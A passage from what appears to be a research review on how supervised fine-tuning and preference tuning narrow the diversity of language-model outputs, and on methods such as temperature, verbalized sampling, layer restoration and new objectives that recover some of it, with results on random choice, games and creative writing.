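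Voting can lower accuracy when the most common answer is wrong. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, it lowered accuracy for both the base model (from 10.0 to 8.6 per cent) and the tuned models (from 8.6 to 6.9 per cent for Think), so the problem doesn't depend on post-training.

### Other comparisons by stage

Peeperkorn and colleagues reached a different conclusion, naming DPO as the main cause of the lost diversity. They collected 53 story prompts, each with at least 50 stories written by people, and had the models write 50 stories per prompt. Each model's story began with the first 20 tokens of a different human story, because base models given only the prompt often wrote something other than a story. In two generations of OLMo models, SFT and DPO both reduced diversity. RLVR, which only the newer models had, made little difference.

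That judgement rests mainly on two measures that compare the models' stories with human ones. One is recall, the share of human stories that fall close to at least one generated story in embedding space. Recall can fall because a model's stories become more uniform or because they move away from how people write on Reddit, and DPO might cause either. The human openings also add variety to every model's output, which could hide some of the narrowing.

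Khoriaty and colleagues studied the same OLMo 2 checkpoints and found the largest loss at SFT. On a set of general instructions, their surprise-based score fell from 0.481 to 0.329 after SFT, 0.286 after DPO and 0.281 after RLVR, so SFT accounted for about three quarters of the total fall. On prompts chosen to invite varied answers, the score fell from 0.481 to 0.369, 0.312 and 0.303 after the same stages, and SFT accounted for just under two thirds. Because the models were identical, the disagreement must come from the prompts, the sampling or the measures. Khoriaty and colleagues also limited answers to 100 tokens, so their score covers how a story opens but not how it develops.

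The loss that Khoriaty and colleagues attribute to SFT also includes any effect of switching to a chat template. Peeperkorn and colleagues tested final instruct models with and without a chat template and found that using one lowered nearly all the diversity scores.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measures the branching factor, roughly the number of next tokens a model is effectively choosing among, on a story-writing task. SFT caused the largest drop. Starting from the same SFT model, DPO then lowered the figure from 2.35 to 2.17 and PPO lowered it to 2.19, so the choice between them had little effect on it. The branching factor measures choices per token, not variety in whole stories. Karouzos and colleagues cite *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, by O'Mahony and colleagues, as evidence that the reward step causes the loss of variety in creative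 tasks.

Most of these experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) extended the comparison to Olmo 3 with 32 billion and Tülu 3 with 70 billion, using 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests. Answers were already similar after SFT, before any preference tuning, with an average cosine similarity above 0.7 for most requests. DPO and RLVR raised that similarity only modestly at every size. The comparison did not include base models, so it does not show how much variety SFT had removed.

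They suspect that SFT mostly reveals preferences the base model already had. To test this, they fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of them about the five topics used in the test. The model still settled on a favourite image for four of the topics, such as a river for time. Adding one example with the favourite image raised its share to between 48 and 92 per cent, but adding one that compared the topic to food had no effect.

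Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning data can amplify a habit but not introduce one. Their follow-up contradicts the second part of that claim, because the model learned an implausible image for time after training on five to seven copies of the example. A dataset of millions of answers from two teachers would repeat the teachers' habits far more often than that.

### Separating the data from the method

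An experiment on summaries comes closest to varying data and method independently. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained Llama 3.1 8B with several methods on two kinds of data. The first was Reddit summaries with human preferences. The second was news articles, where a summary written by a larger teacher model was always labelled as better than the original summary. They measured SBERT diversity over 16 summaries of each of 500 texts, sampled at a temperature of 1.

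With the human data, SFT alone gave a diversity of 0.46. Adding DPO lowered it to 0.24, and ORPO, which combines imitation and preference training in one stage, gave 0.32. With the teacher's data, diversity fell to 0.07–0.08 for methods that learn from a fixed dataset. PPO and GRPO, which train on the model's own samples using a reward model, gave 0.22 and 0.25. Switching from human to teacher data therefore cut DPO's diversity by about two thirds, while using PPO or GRPO instead of a fixed-dataset method roughly tripled diversity with the teacher's data.

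The extra variety under GRPO didn't reduce quality. A judge model preferred GRPO's news summaries to human ones 80 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for DPO's. Models trained on the teacher's data also repeated its phrasing. A stock sequence beginning "The article discusses" appeared in about 10 per cent of their summaries, nearly the same rate as in the teacher's own, but in only 0.2 per cent of human summaries.

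The two datasets differ in subject as well as in who wrote the answers, so the comparison doesn't show that the teacher alone caused the loss. The preference labels also always favored the teacher's summary, so learning the preference in this experiment was almost the same as imitating the teacher, a narrow source.

The design of *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) would help show which stage loses variety, although the paper measures values rather than diversity. It compares SFT alone with four longer sequences that add DPO, GRPO, or both in either order. It also uses balanced data before the final stage so that most models enter that stage without a strong leaning.

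A similar experiment on diversity could start from one base model and two sets of SFT answers to the same prompts, matched in length and quality. Two teacher models would write one set, and many people and models would write the other. Researchers would fine-tune the base model on each set, then train four versions of each resulting model on the same preference pairs: one by SFT on the preferred answers, one by DPO, one by reinforcement learning with a reward model, and one by DPO with the preferred answer in each pair chosen at random. The last version would train on the same text for the same number of steps but learn nothing about preferences.

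If preferences cause the narrowing, DPO with the real labels should leave less variety than either DPO with shuffled labels or SFT on the preferred answers, regardless of which SFT set came first. If the fine-tuning data are mainly responsible, all versions built on the same SFT set should be about equally varied. A mixed result is also possible, perhaps like the Olmo 3 figures, in which DPO removed more variety from the model that started with more. Scoring correct answers separately after each stage would show whether that extra loss was among correct or incorrect answers.

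## Whether the lost variety can be recovered

Comparing checkpoints shows when a model's answers became more alike, but not whether the model can still produce the missing ones. If a different prompt or sampling setting brings them back, the comparison measured the model's default behavior. Answers that return only after someone changes the weights are unavailable to users of the finished model. Researchers have tried remedies ranging from raising the temperature, which requires no retraining, to new training objectives.

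### Raising the temperature

A higher temperature flattens the whole distribution over next tokens, and most tokens in a model's vocabulary are wrong in any given place. For example, a model might give its most likely token a probability of 90 per cent, split 9 per cent equally among ten other good tokens, and spread the last 1 per cent over 100,000 bad ones.

| Temperature | Favourite | Other good tokens | Bad tokens |
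|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1.5 | 26% | 12% | 61% |
| 2 | 3% | 3% | 94% |

At 1.5, the good alternatives have gained 3 percentage points and the bad tokens 60.

In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied 14 models and found distributions of this general shape, with a steep fall over the first few tokens and then a long tail in which good and bad tokens are mixed together. They call these problems failures of "shape" and "order" calibration, but they don't use "calibration" to mean agreement between confidence and accuracy.

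In one of their examples, Qwen3.5-35B writes a very short story that begins with "In". Choosing the next token ranked 507th gives "Inebriated by the scent of rain on hot asphalt", and a judge model scored the resulting story 10 out of 10. The token ranked 208th gives "Ineeded to write a story", which scored 7, below the pass mark of 9. Another story that scored 10, set in Darth Vader's castle, starts from a token ranked about 35,000th. Top-k and similar cutoffs select tokens by rank or probability, so they can't keep the good openings without also keeping many bad ones.

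To measure how much diversity cutoffs remove, Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested each method at the best temperature and settings that kept at least 80 per cent of answers valid. Embedding diversity was 0.25 with no cutoff or with top-p, 0.29 with min-p (which drops tokens far less probable than the leading one) and 0.33 with top-k. An artificial filter that allowed only judge-approved tokens for the first two steps reached 0.40. Scores varied widely between tests, with standard deviations of 0.11 to 0.15, and the judge agreed with human labels only 81 per cent of the time. The filter is impractical because it has to complete and judge a text for every candidate token, but it shows that the model assigns some probability to good alternatives that ordinary sampling misses.

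Variety is harder to recover in longer text. A proof shows that if probabilities fall geometrically with rank, and nearly every answer has to be valid, the effective number of different answers is at most about 1/2^m of the possible number, where m is the number of points at which the text could validly branch. With ten such points, that is at most about a thousandth. Short answers from a closed list are easier. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to name a random US state, a cutoff based only on the number of valid next tokens recovered all the variety without admitting errors, but nobody knows that number for a story.

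Tuning can also make the gap between the top two answers too wide for any usable temperature to correct. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to choose A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent, giving one answer per call. It answered A in all 200 calls. Across their tests, the raw scores of the two leading tokens differed by between 3.75 and more than 16. With a gap of 14, a 70–30 split needs a temperature of 14/log(0.7/0.3), or about 17. The programming interface allows at most 2, at which B would appear about once in 1,100 calls. With the smallest gap, 3.75, B would appear 13 per cent of the time at a temperature of 2.

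Raising the temperature is therefore a poor test of which answers a model can still produce. If it fails to restore variety, another method may still recover the missing answers. Banayeeanzade and colleagues also do not settle how much of the problem comes from pretraining and how much from later stages.

### Asking for several answers at once

Verbalized sampling is the best-known prompting remedy. In the standard version, the user asks the model to write five possible responses, each with a numerical probability, and to sample them at random from the full distribution. In another version, the user asks for responses from the tails, each with a probability below 0.10. Zhang and colleagues, whose account of typicality bias motivated the method, reason that a tuned model gives the most typical response to any prompt. A request for one joke therefore gets the most typical joke, while a request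 for several jokes with probabilities should get something like the spread of jokes in the pretraining data.

In tests on poems, stories and jokes, with 100 prompts for each and 30 samples per prompt, verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much semantic diversity as asking for one response at a time. The most informative result comes from poem continuations by the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 checkpoints. The base model scored 45.4 per cent on embedding diversity. With direct prompting, the score fell to 20.8 per cent after SFT and 10.8 per cent after DPO, which is 23.8 per cent of the base model's score. With verbalized sampling, it stayed at about 30 per cent at every stage, and the score after DPO was 66.8 per cent of the base model's.

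DPO therefore halved diversity under one prompt but hardly changed it under the other, so changing the prompt recovered most of the diversity that DPO removed in this test. It didn't recover the diversity already lost after SFT, when the score fell from 45 to 30. Part of that remaining gap may exist because incoherent text raised the base model's score.

The method's standard prompt lowered judged quality in *Verbalized Sampling*'s comparison of model sizes, although the paper says the method increases diversity without harming quality. The drop was smaller in larger models, which also gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones. Versions that had the model reason first, or that spread the request over several turns, improved quality in the larger models. Asking for too many responses in one call made them worse.

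It's less clear that the probabilities matter. Human raters compared pairs of outputs on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| | One response per call | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for a plain list produced nearly all the gain for jokes but almost none for stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for probabilities didn't help on simple questions with many correct answers. With up to 100 answers, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model covered 92 per cent of the correct ones when asked for all the answers and 89 per cent with the original verbalized-sampling prompt. For GPT-4o, the figures were 93 and 78 per cent.

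### Lists and independent draws

When a model lists several answers in one reply, each answer can depend on the earlier ones, so the model can avoid repeating itself, which it can't do across separate calls. A varied list shows that the model can produce different answers, but not how often it would give each one.

Average distance between answers can also stay high when a model repeats the same answers from one list to the next. Suppose a model returns the same five unrelated jokes in each of six calls. Of the 435 pairs among the 30 jokes, 360 would contain two different jokes, so the set would score 83 per cent of the maximum with only five distinct jokes. A count of distinct answers would reveal the repetition. Verbalized sampling did well on that kind of measure in Zhang and colleagues' own tests, where it covered more of the correct answers to open-ended questions than their baselines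 did, with precision close to 1.

Software can draw one item at random from the model's list, weighted by the probabilities the model stated. Zhang and colleagues used this method to simulate people deciding whether to donate to a charity. With verbalized sampling, GPT-4.1 produced donation amounts about as realistic as those from a smaller model fine-tuned on the human conversations. The method makes separate calls independent, but it draws from probabilities that the model wrote down, which can differ greatly from its behaviour when asked for one answer.

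Jang and colleagues compared asking a model for one draw per call with asking it to describe the whole distribution or list examples from it. Their error score is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, so 0 is a perfect match and 1 means no overlap. Across five tasks that specified a distribution, eight ways of asking for one draw had average errors of 0.43 to 0.52, including prompts with worked examples, an explicit warning about bias or step-by-step reasoning. Asking for a description or a list gave an error of 0.03, but the instructions already specified the distribution, so describing it took little more than repeating them. A better test used 100 opinion questions from real surveys, where the model had to know the distribution itself. A single description had an error of 0.22, compared with 0.46 for the pooled answers of 100 simulated respondents.

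Changing the prompt between calls restores some variety without a list. Shuffling the answer options, rewording the question and moving the description of the respondent reduced the error on the survey questions from 0.46 to 0.36 with the same number of calls. These changes were chosen at random from 36 combinations. Changing only spaces, punctuation and a prefix barely changed the variety of answers. A temperature of 1.5 helped, but much less than rewording. On open-ended questions put to four other models, paraphrasing raised entropy by 0.98 nats, or about 2.7 times as many effective answers.

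Any added spread reduces the error of a model that always gives the same answer, so a lower error alone doesn't mean the variety is realistic. Jang and colleagues checked whether it was with two open models. After rewording, the pooled answers moved towards the distribution the model itself described and ended closer to it than to an even split. The rewording seems to have brought out real information about opinions, although nobody knows why reordering the options has this effect.

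### Removing the chat template

The chat template, which marks the user's and assistant's turns, is another part of the prompt that can be changed. Fine-tuning examples use the same markers, so the markers can become a cue for the habits learned from those examples. In story completion and free-form writing, they keep answers similar in meaning even at high temperatures. Models give their most varied answers with minimal formatting.

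Dropping the template can make a model worse at some tasks. When one model was fine-tuned with several prompt formats, its performance on school maths and on following checkable instructions depended heavily on whether the prompt format matched the one used in training, while its performance on general knowledge tests barely did. Someone collecting story ideas might therefore leave the template out, but doing so for maths would be a bad idea.

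If a model's variety returns when the chat template's markers are removed, its narrow output was a default triggered by those markers. In an older example, text-davinci-002's habit of favoring certain numbers largely disappeared when the prompt imitated a Python session. But the template can't explain the whole loss, because Jang and colleagues found that variety also falls when only the weights change.

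### Undoing part of the tuning

Researchers subtracted a base model's weights from those of its tuned version, then added different multiples of this difference, or update, back to the base model while keeping the prompt fixed. Qwen2.5's average error on five tasks with a specified distribution rose from 0.198 with none of the update to 0.459 with the full update and 0.519 with 1.25 times the update. The corresponding figures for OLMo 2 and its SFT update were 0.236, 0.317 and 0.410.

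This effect can occur without preference tuning. Mistral 7B's instruct model, which its developers say was trained with SFT and no RLHF, had an error of 0.45, compared with 0.20 for its base model. In OLMo 2, the error rose by about 0.09 with SFT, by the same amount with DPO and by 0.03 with RLVR. All three base models that Jang and colleagues tested failed both uneven five-option tasks, so undoing the tuning restores only a mediocre ability to draw at random.

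A more selective repair restores only some of the base model's layers, the successive blocks of computation that make up a language model. In *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026) replaced one continuous stretch of a tuned model's layers with the base model's. To choose the stretch, they used requests for a random digit or letter within a given range, for which the model's probabilities can be read without generating text. They chose the stretch whose replacement gave the highest entropy over valid answers, as long as the total probability of valid answers stayed at 90 per cent or more of the tuned model's. The search took up to an hour on one GPU, and the resulting model runs no slower than the tuned one.

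On poems, stories and jokes, restoration raised embedding diversity by 42.5 per cent on average and lowered judged quality by 2.1 per cent. Averaging the weights of the base and tuned models raised diversity less, by 27.3 per cent, and lowered quality more, by 6.0 per cent. On open-ended questions, restoration increased the share of correct answers found in 128 samples by 169.5 per cent and lowered precision by 1.8 per cent. Restoration still helped at a temperature of 1.5, and combining it with verbalized sampling found more correct answers than verbalized sampling alone, so these remedies don't all recover the same variety.

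The restored models also solved more school maths problems at every number of attempts from 1 to 64. But the test used only problems that the tuned model got wrong when it always took the most probable token, which gives any altered model an advantage. The averaged model also improved on these problems, but by less.

The paper's view that the loss sits in particular layers fits Llama 3.1 8B best, where restoring 6 of 32 layers was enough. For Qwen2.5 7B, the method restored the last 16 of 28 layers (12 to 27, counting from zero). A control experiment also restored the last 16 layers and should have produced the same model, yet the paper reports much lower precision for it, so at least one of the published layer ranges seems to be wrong. All three models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters. The method needs the weights of both the base and the tuned model, so users of most commercial assistants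 can't apply it.

### Changing the training objective

Developers can try to avoid the loss in the first place. Soft Preference Learning, the method in which Slocum and colleagues weight the two parts of the KL penalty separately, maximises

expected reward + α × entropy − β × cross-entropy

The cross-entropy is the average of −log π_ref(y) over the tuned model's answers, so it charges for answers that the reference model rarely gives. The best possible model is then

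π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) × exp(r(y)/α)

With α equal to β, this is the usual RLHF optimum. With α at 1 and β at 0.1, a 55 per cent majority among raters stays at 55 per cent if the reference model gives both answers equally often, instead of growing to 88. The method can train directly on pairs, using a modified DPO loss for a preferred answer A and a rejected answer B:

−log σ(α log[π(A)/π(B)] − β log[π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)])

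Here σ is the logistic function, and ordinary DPO again has α equal to β. Entropy-controlled DPO uses the same loss but writes α as β times a multiplier. A multiplier above 1 makes the distribution flatter than under ordinary DPO, and a multiplier below 1 makes it sharper.

The formula also shows a possible drawback of the extra variety. Raising the ordinary optimum to the power β/α gives the same result, so the method amounts to applying a temperature of α/β to whole answers. This avoids the build-up of bad tokens that occurs in ordinary temperature sampling, but it weakens the reference model's influence. If the reference model produces a garbled answer a million times less often than a fluent one, a β/α of 0.1 reduces that ratio to only a factor of four. Any further suppression of garbled answers has to come from the reward model. A higher α may also vary only the wording.

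Diverse Preference Optimization keeps the DPO loss but changes how the preference pairs are chosen. For each prompt, the model writes a pool of answers, and a reward model scores them. The preferred answer is the most unusual one above a quality threshold, and the rejected answer is the most common one below it. Training therefore rewards unusual answers only when they are good, but what counts as unusual depends on the chosen diversity measure. A workshop paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning found that stories still had uniform openings and emotional arcs after diversity-preserving training. A measure based on vocabulary or overall topic could easily miss both.

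Dierking and colleagues let developers specify what should vary. They set a target for how often each perspective should appear and add a penalty for departing from it. In the best possible model, the share of a perspective s is

share(s) ∝ p(s)^(1−w) × q(s)^w

where p is its share under ordinary RLHF, q is its target share, and w, between 0 and 1, grows with the penalty. If RLHF alone would give a 98–2 split and the target is 50–50, a w of 0.5 gives about 88–12, and a w of 0.9 gives 60–40. Answers within each perspective keep the proportions they have under RLHF, so a model could express both sides of a dispute and still word each of them the same way every time. In two preliminary runs on a Llama 3 model, the method moved the mix of views on one cultural dimension towards its target while ordinary reward training continued on another.

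*PRISM* (2026; unrelated to the prompt set of the same name) trains a model to vary its samples on demand. Models trained this way kept their diversity during later reinforcement learning in maths and programming, while models that started from standard SFT lost it.

### Steering a model trained towards one side

Telling a model which position to take is another way to distinguish its defaults from lost abilities. Dierking and colleagues did this in their one-sided training experiments, where each question describes an everyday decision with two possible actions, such as planning a trip in detail or leaving it open. They counted a question as steerable only if the model chose the matching action whichever side's principle it was told to follow. In a separate recognition test, they described one side's principle and asked the model which action expressed it. The table gives averages over twelve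 SFT runs of Llama 3.1, two for each cultural dimension, on questions not used in training.

| Share of questions | Before training | After one-sided SFT | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default answer is on the trained side | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Model follows either side when told to | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Model recognises both sides' answers | 76% | 11% | 94% |

One-sided SFT changed much more than the model's default behavior. When told to take the other side, the model still nearly always chose the trained side's action. It usually failed the recognition test on the same questions, so refusal to follow the instruction explains only a small part of the loss.

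The last column shows results after further training on recognition questions alone, covering both sides. Most of the recovery took only a few updates, and the trained default largely survived. This suggests that the first round of training had suppressed the ability rather than erased it, though the evidence is indirect. Recognition ended well above its original level, so the extra training must have taught the models something new. The recognition and steering prompts are also worded similarly, which could help the training carry over from one to the other. After this training, seven of the twelve models put less than 20 per cent of their probability on the two answer letters, which makes their scores less reliable. But the other five kept at least half on those letters, and their steerability averaged 95 per cent.

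A smaller experiment on political survey questions fits the recognition explanation less well. SFT towards one group's views lowered steerability from 46 to 31 per cent, but recognition rose from 13 to 33 per cent. Recognition training then raised steerability to 66 per cent and recognition to 64 per cent. This training therefore appears to restore steerability even where a loss of recognition didn't cause the decline.

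The loss was also much smaller when the models answered in their own words. A judge rated how well their answers followed the requested side, from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. When the models were told to take the side that training opposed, their score fell from 6.28 to 5.12, and recognition training raised it to 6.63. A model that almost never picked the option for that side could still argue for it. All the training had used two-option questions, so much of the collapse in the table is specific to that format.

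The training was deliberately one-sided, whereas ordinary assistants learn from a much broader mixture of data. Dierking and colleagues also ran RLHF with some of the preference labels reversed. At the weakest KL penalty, the model's default answer was on the trained side for 92 per cent of questions when the labels were unanimous, 93 per cent when a quarter were reversed and 70 per cent when 45 per cent were reversed. A commercial assistant would therefore probably lose much less steerability, except on subjects where its training data are nearly unanimous.

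### Which losses are defaults

For creative writing, preference tuning seems mainly to change what a model writes by default. The clearest evidence comes from the Tulu 3 poems, where asking for several answers removed nearly all of DPO's effect on variety. Larger models gained more from such requests, so changed defaults may account for more of the loss in current assistants than in the small models used in most of the research.

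The variety that SFT removed from those poems is more likely to have been lost from the weights, because prompting didn't bring it back and restoring layers in other models added variety that prompting had missed. Without a quality filter on the base model's poems, it is unclear how much of their extra variety was worth having.

A model's ability to vary its responses between identical calls also depends on its weights. Neither instructions nor temperatures within the permitted range restored this ability in GPT-4o, and in the open models it weakened as the tuning update grew. Rewording the prompt for each call avoids the problem by adding randomness from outside the model. One-sided training nearly eliminated steerability on two-option questions but left much of it intact in free writing.

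## Random choice, games and creative writing

A predictable model does badly at drawing lots, games of bluff and writing that should surprise the reader, although it suits most people who ask an assistant a question, since they want one good answer and aren't harmed if everyone else gets the same one. West and Potts (2025) tested all three tasks in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*. They compared the Llama 3.1 base models with 8 and 70 billion parameters to four tuned versions of each, which were Meta's Llama-Instruct and the Tulu 3 checkpoints after SFT, DPO and the final RLVR stage. The Tulu checkpoints form a sequence, so the change from SFT to DPO estimates the effect of preference tuning.

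### Random numbers

In the simplest test, each model gave a random integer from 0 to 10 in 1,500 separate replies. The base models' answers were fairly even, though 7 was already their most common choice. The tuned models gave 7 far more often, and Llama-Instruct gave it most of the time. The tuned models' chi-squared distance from an even spread was at least roughly ten times that of the base models. Among the tuned models, the SFT model gave the most even answers, so DPO probably added to the unevenness. Larger models gave less even answers than smaller ones, even without tuning.

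West and Potts raised the temperature of each smaller tuned model to a point where its next token was at least as uncertain as the base model's, but the numbers it produced were still less evenly distributed than the base model's. Much of the extra randomness went to tokens that weren't valid answers.

Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, calculated the probability of each number directly to avoid sampling noise. For integers from 1 to 30, all 15 tuned models spread probability less evenly than their base models, but the size of the change varied widely. On a scale where 0 is an even spread and 0.967 is the maximum unevenness, Gemma 3 4B went from 0.135 to 0.966, giving 17 practically every time after tuning, while SmolLM2 1.7B went only from 0.145 to 0.260.

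Only three of the 15 tuned models had the same most frequent number as their base model. This counts against the idea that tuning merely amplifies tendencies from pretraining, although a base model that chooses almost evenly has little tendency to amplify. The prompts also differed, since the base models saw two worked examples and the tuned models a chat template. The narrowness does not depend on one particular number either. The main model that Jang and colleagues tested chose 42 in 78 per cent of draws from 1 to 100. When they told it not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52 per cent of draws.

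The results were different when West and Potts asked for ten numbers in one reply. Among the 70-billion-parameter models, the final Tulu model had a chi-squared score of 18.3, against 29.2 for the base model (lower is more even). The SFT and DPO checkpoints also beat the base model, with 21.8 and 22.9, but Llama-Instruct scored 43.6. At 8 billion parameters, the base model was still the most even by a wide margin.

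The tuned models achieved this evenness largely by avoiding repeats. Ten independent draws from 11 numbers contain about three repeats on average, and only about one list in 650 has none. The base models' lists most often had three repeats, while every tuned model's lists most often had none. A list without repeats uses ten of the 11 numbers once each, so the overall count looks even. Such a list is also easier to predict, because only two numbers remain after the first nine. An observer who knows the model avoids repeats can guess the tenth number half the time, compared with 9 per cent of the time for a random draw.

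When a model lists many numbers in one reply, an even spread isn't evidence that it can choose at random. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) criticises earlier work for taking all its numbers from one reply. A bad result when the model is asked for one number at a time reflects only its default answer to one prompt, so a model that always picks 7 might still write varied stories.

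### Games against an informed opponent

In rock paper scissors, a player who chooses each move at random a third of the time breaks even on average against anyone. Suppose a player instead chooses rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each. An opponent who knows this can play paper every round. Paper beats rock in half the rounds and loses to scissors in a quarter, so the opponent averages 25 more wins than losses per 100 rounds.

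West and Potts gave a computer opponent access to the probabilities the model assigned to its own next move, and the opponent countered the most likely move. Each model played 500 games of ten rounds. In a second game, hide and seek, the model chose one of seven hiding places and the opponent searched the place the model was most likely to choose. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost for the 70-billion-parameter models.

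| Model | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 71.4 |
| Base | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tulu after SFT | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tulu after DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu after RLVR | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −50.1 | −38.0 |

Even the base model did not play randomly. It lost 49 per cent of its rounds of rock paper scissors, so its most likely move had an average probability of about a half, compared with a third under random play. Llama-Instruct lost 67 per cent, and in hide and seek the opponent found it 69 per cent of the time.

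SFT lowered the Tulu model's score by 6 points in rock paper scissors and 45 in hide and seek, and DPO lowered it by a further 13 and 36. DPO also lowered both scores in the 8-billion-parameter models, by 10 and 32 points. This is fairly direct evidence that preference tuning makes a model more predictable, although it comes from one training recipe on one family of base models.

The scores for rock paper scissors may understate how easily an opponent could exploit some models, because the opponent maximised its chance of winning each round and ignored its chance of losing. Against a model that plays rock 46 per cent of the time, scissors 44 and paper 10, the opponent would choose paper and gain a net 2 points per 100 rounds, whereas rock would gain 34.

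Current models have similar trouble. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and three open models on a two-player game called matching pennies. One player, Row, wins more when the two choices match, and the other, Column, wins more when they differ. Foster then raised Row's prize for matching on one option, Top. In theory, Row should still play Top half the time. If Row plays it more often, Column will avoid the match, and Row won't collect the larger prize.

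When the prize was eight times the basic amount, all six models, reasoning before they answered, chose Top 95 to 99.7 per cent of the time. So did 96 per cent of the people in the original experiment, so the weakness isn't unique to language models. Foster read a sample of the replies and found that many worked out the correct mixture and then settled on one option anyway. This is understandable because a single reply has to end with one choice. The failure appears only when someone runs the same prompt many times and gets the same choice.

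The models didn't follow the probabilities even when the prompt specified them. When one option was meant to be more likely, Haiku and Gemini chose it every time, and Luna chose the less likely one in only 6 of 960 replies. With access to a random-number tool, the three models chose the less likely option 179, 168 and 178 times, close to the expected 166. But models don't always use such a tool. In the game with larger prizes, one open model, Gemma 4, drew a random number in just 7 per cent of its decisions.

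When the models could see their previous choices, they alternated too regularly. Asked to choose each option half the time, Gemma 4 produced exactly five of each in all 48 of its ten-choice sequences. Independent draws would do so in about 12. The lists without repeats show the same kind of evenness. Foster tested no base models, so the experiment can't show how much of the problem comes from tuning.

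Software can easily supply random numbers, so neither of these tasks is a strong practical reason to prefer a base model. But a random-number generator can't replace a model for writing stories, because it can't identify which unexpected ideas are worth writing about.

### Originality in a single piece

Studies of creative writing often use "creativity" for three things: quality (how good one piece is), originality (how far one piece departs from what readers expect) and range (how much the pieces in a set differ from each other). One can change without the others. *IDEAFix* (2026), for example, reports that prompts can make individual ideas more novel while different models' ideas remain much alike.

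Researchers have shown that preference tuning narrows the range of models' creative writing, at least when users ask for one piece at a time. The evidence on originality mostly concerns post-training as a whole rather than preference tuning alone, and judged quality usually rises.

West and Potts measured originality with small poetry contests. The 70-billion-parameter base model, Llama-Instruct and the final Tulu model each supplied five four-line poems on each of four topics: coffee, sleep, the weather and smartphones. Online raters compared pairs of poems for originality, pleasantness or preference. Each topic had a separate contest for each of these three criteria, making 12 contests of 15 poems, with 60 comparisons in each and 720 in all.

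The base model's poems won for originality on all four topics but never for pleasantness, where the tuned models won two topics each. The tuned models also won for preference on three topics. The base model won on the fourth, even though its poems had the lowest median rank on preference. Raters' preferences correlated with pleasantness (a rank correlation of 0.34) but hardly at all with originality (−0.08). Preference tuning on judgements like these would therefore reward poems for being pleasant but hardly for being original.

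The contest is weak evidence about the typical poem. Each poem appeared in only eight comparisons on average, and West and Potts counted the best of five poems. A model whose poems vary more has a better chance of producing the most original one, even if its average poem is no more original. The similarity of the tuned models' poems could also have made them seem stale. All five of Llama-Instruct's poems about sleep begin with the word "Softly", and a rater who had just seen one might well have marked down the next.

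The contest also didn't include the SFT or DPO checkpoints, so it can't isolate the effect of preference tuning. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) studied stories from each training stage of two 7-billion model families, OLMo 2 and Zephyr. They used a base model from the other family to measure how predictable each story was, token by token. After SFT, OLMo 2's stories were 9.2 per cent less surprising than those from its own base model, and Zephyr's were 24.9 per cent less surprising. After DPO the reductions were 7.0 and 24.0 per cent, so by this measure preference tuning didn't make the stories any more predictable than SFT had.

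The result changed when each family's own fully tuned model served as the reader. The DPO stories were considerably more predictable to that model than the SFT stories, relative to the family's base model. DPO may therefore have moved the stories towards a family-specific style without making them more predictable in general. For Zephyr, though, the reader was the same DPO model that wrote the DPO stories, and models predict their own writing well.

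Unpredictability is only a rough measure of originality, since nonsense is unpredictable too. Model judges may not be any better. When Nik Khah and Bahreini asked judges which of two texts was "more creative", every tuned judge failed a basic check on whether it preferred a story to the same words in random order. Zephyr's SFT model chose the scrambled version 87 per cent of the time. The same judges passed when asked which text was "better". These were small models, but the result is a reason to test a judge before trusting its creativity scores.

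### The quality of a single piece

The base model's poems ranked low, which suggests that tuning makes individual pieces more appealing to ordinary readers. Recent evidence is mixed on whether tuned models can satisfy experts.

In *Skill Training with Corruption and Reconstruction Loop* (2026), a language model wrote short-drama scripts using writing skills learned from novels. In blind comparisons, a professional screenwriter preferred the AI scripts to the human originals in 9 of 15 pairs. Random choice would give at least 9 about 30 per cent of the time, so this doesn't show that the AI scripts were better, but it would be a surprising result if they were plainly worse. *Fabula* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues in which leading models wrote short prose in the styles of particular authors. After fine-tuning on those authors' work, the models succeeded with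 expert judges in blind tests. This fine-tuning is further imitation training, so the result shows what a model can do after a change of data and doesn't measure its default writing.

*Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) compared GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 with a model trained for fiction. The two assistants were strong on clarity and local consistency but scored below 8 per cent on leaving a mystery unresolved, compared with 32.2 per cent for the fiction model. The paper suggests that assistants learn to answer questions and resolve uncertainty, which helps users but often weakens stories. This is plausible, but the models were trained on different data, and the comparison doesn't test whether preference tuning is responsible.

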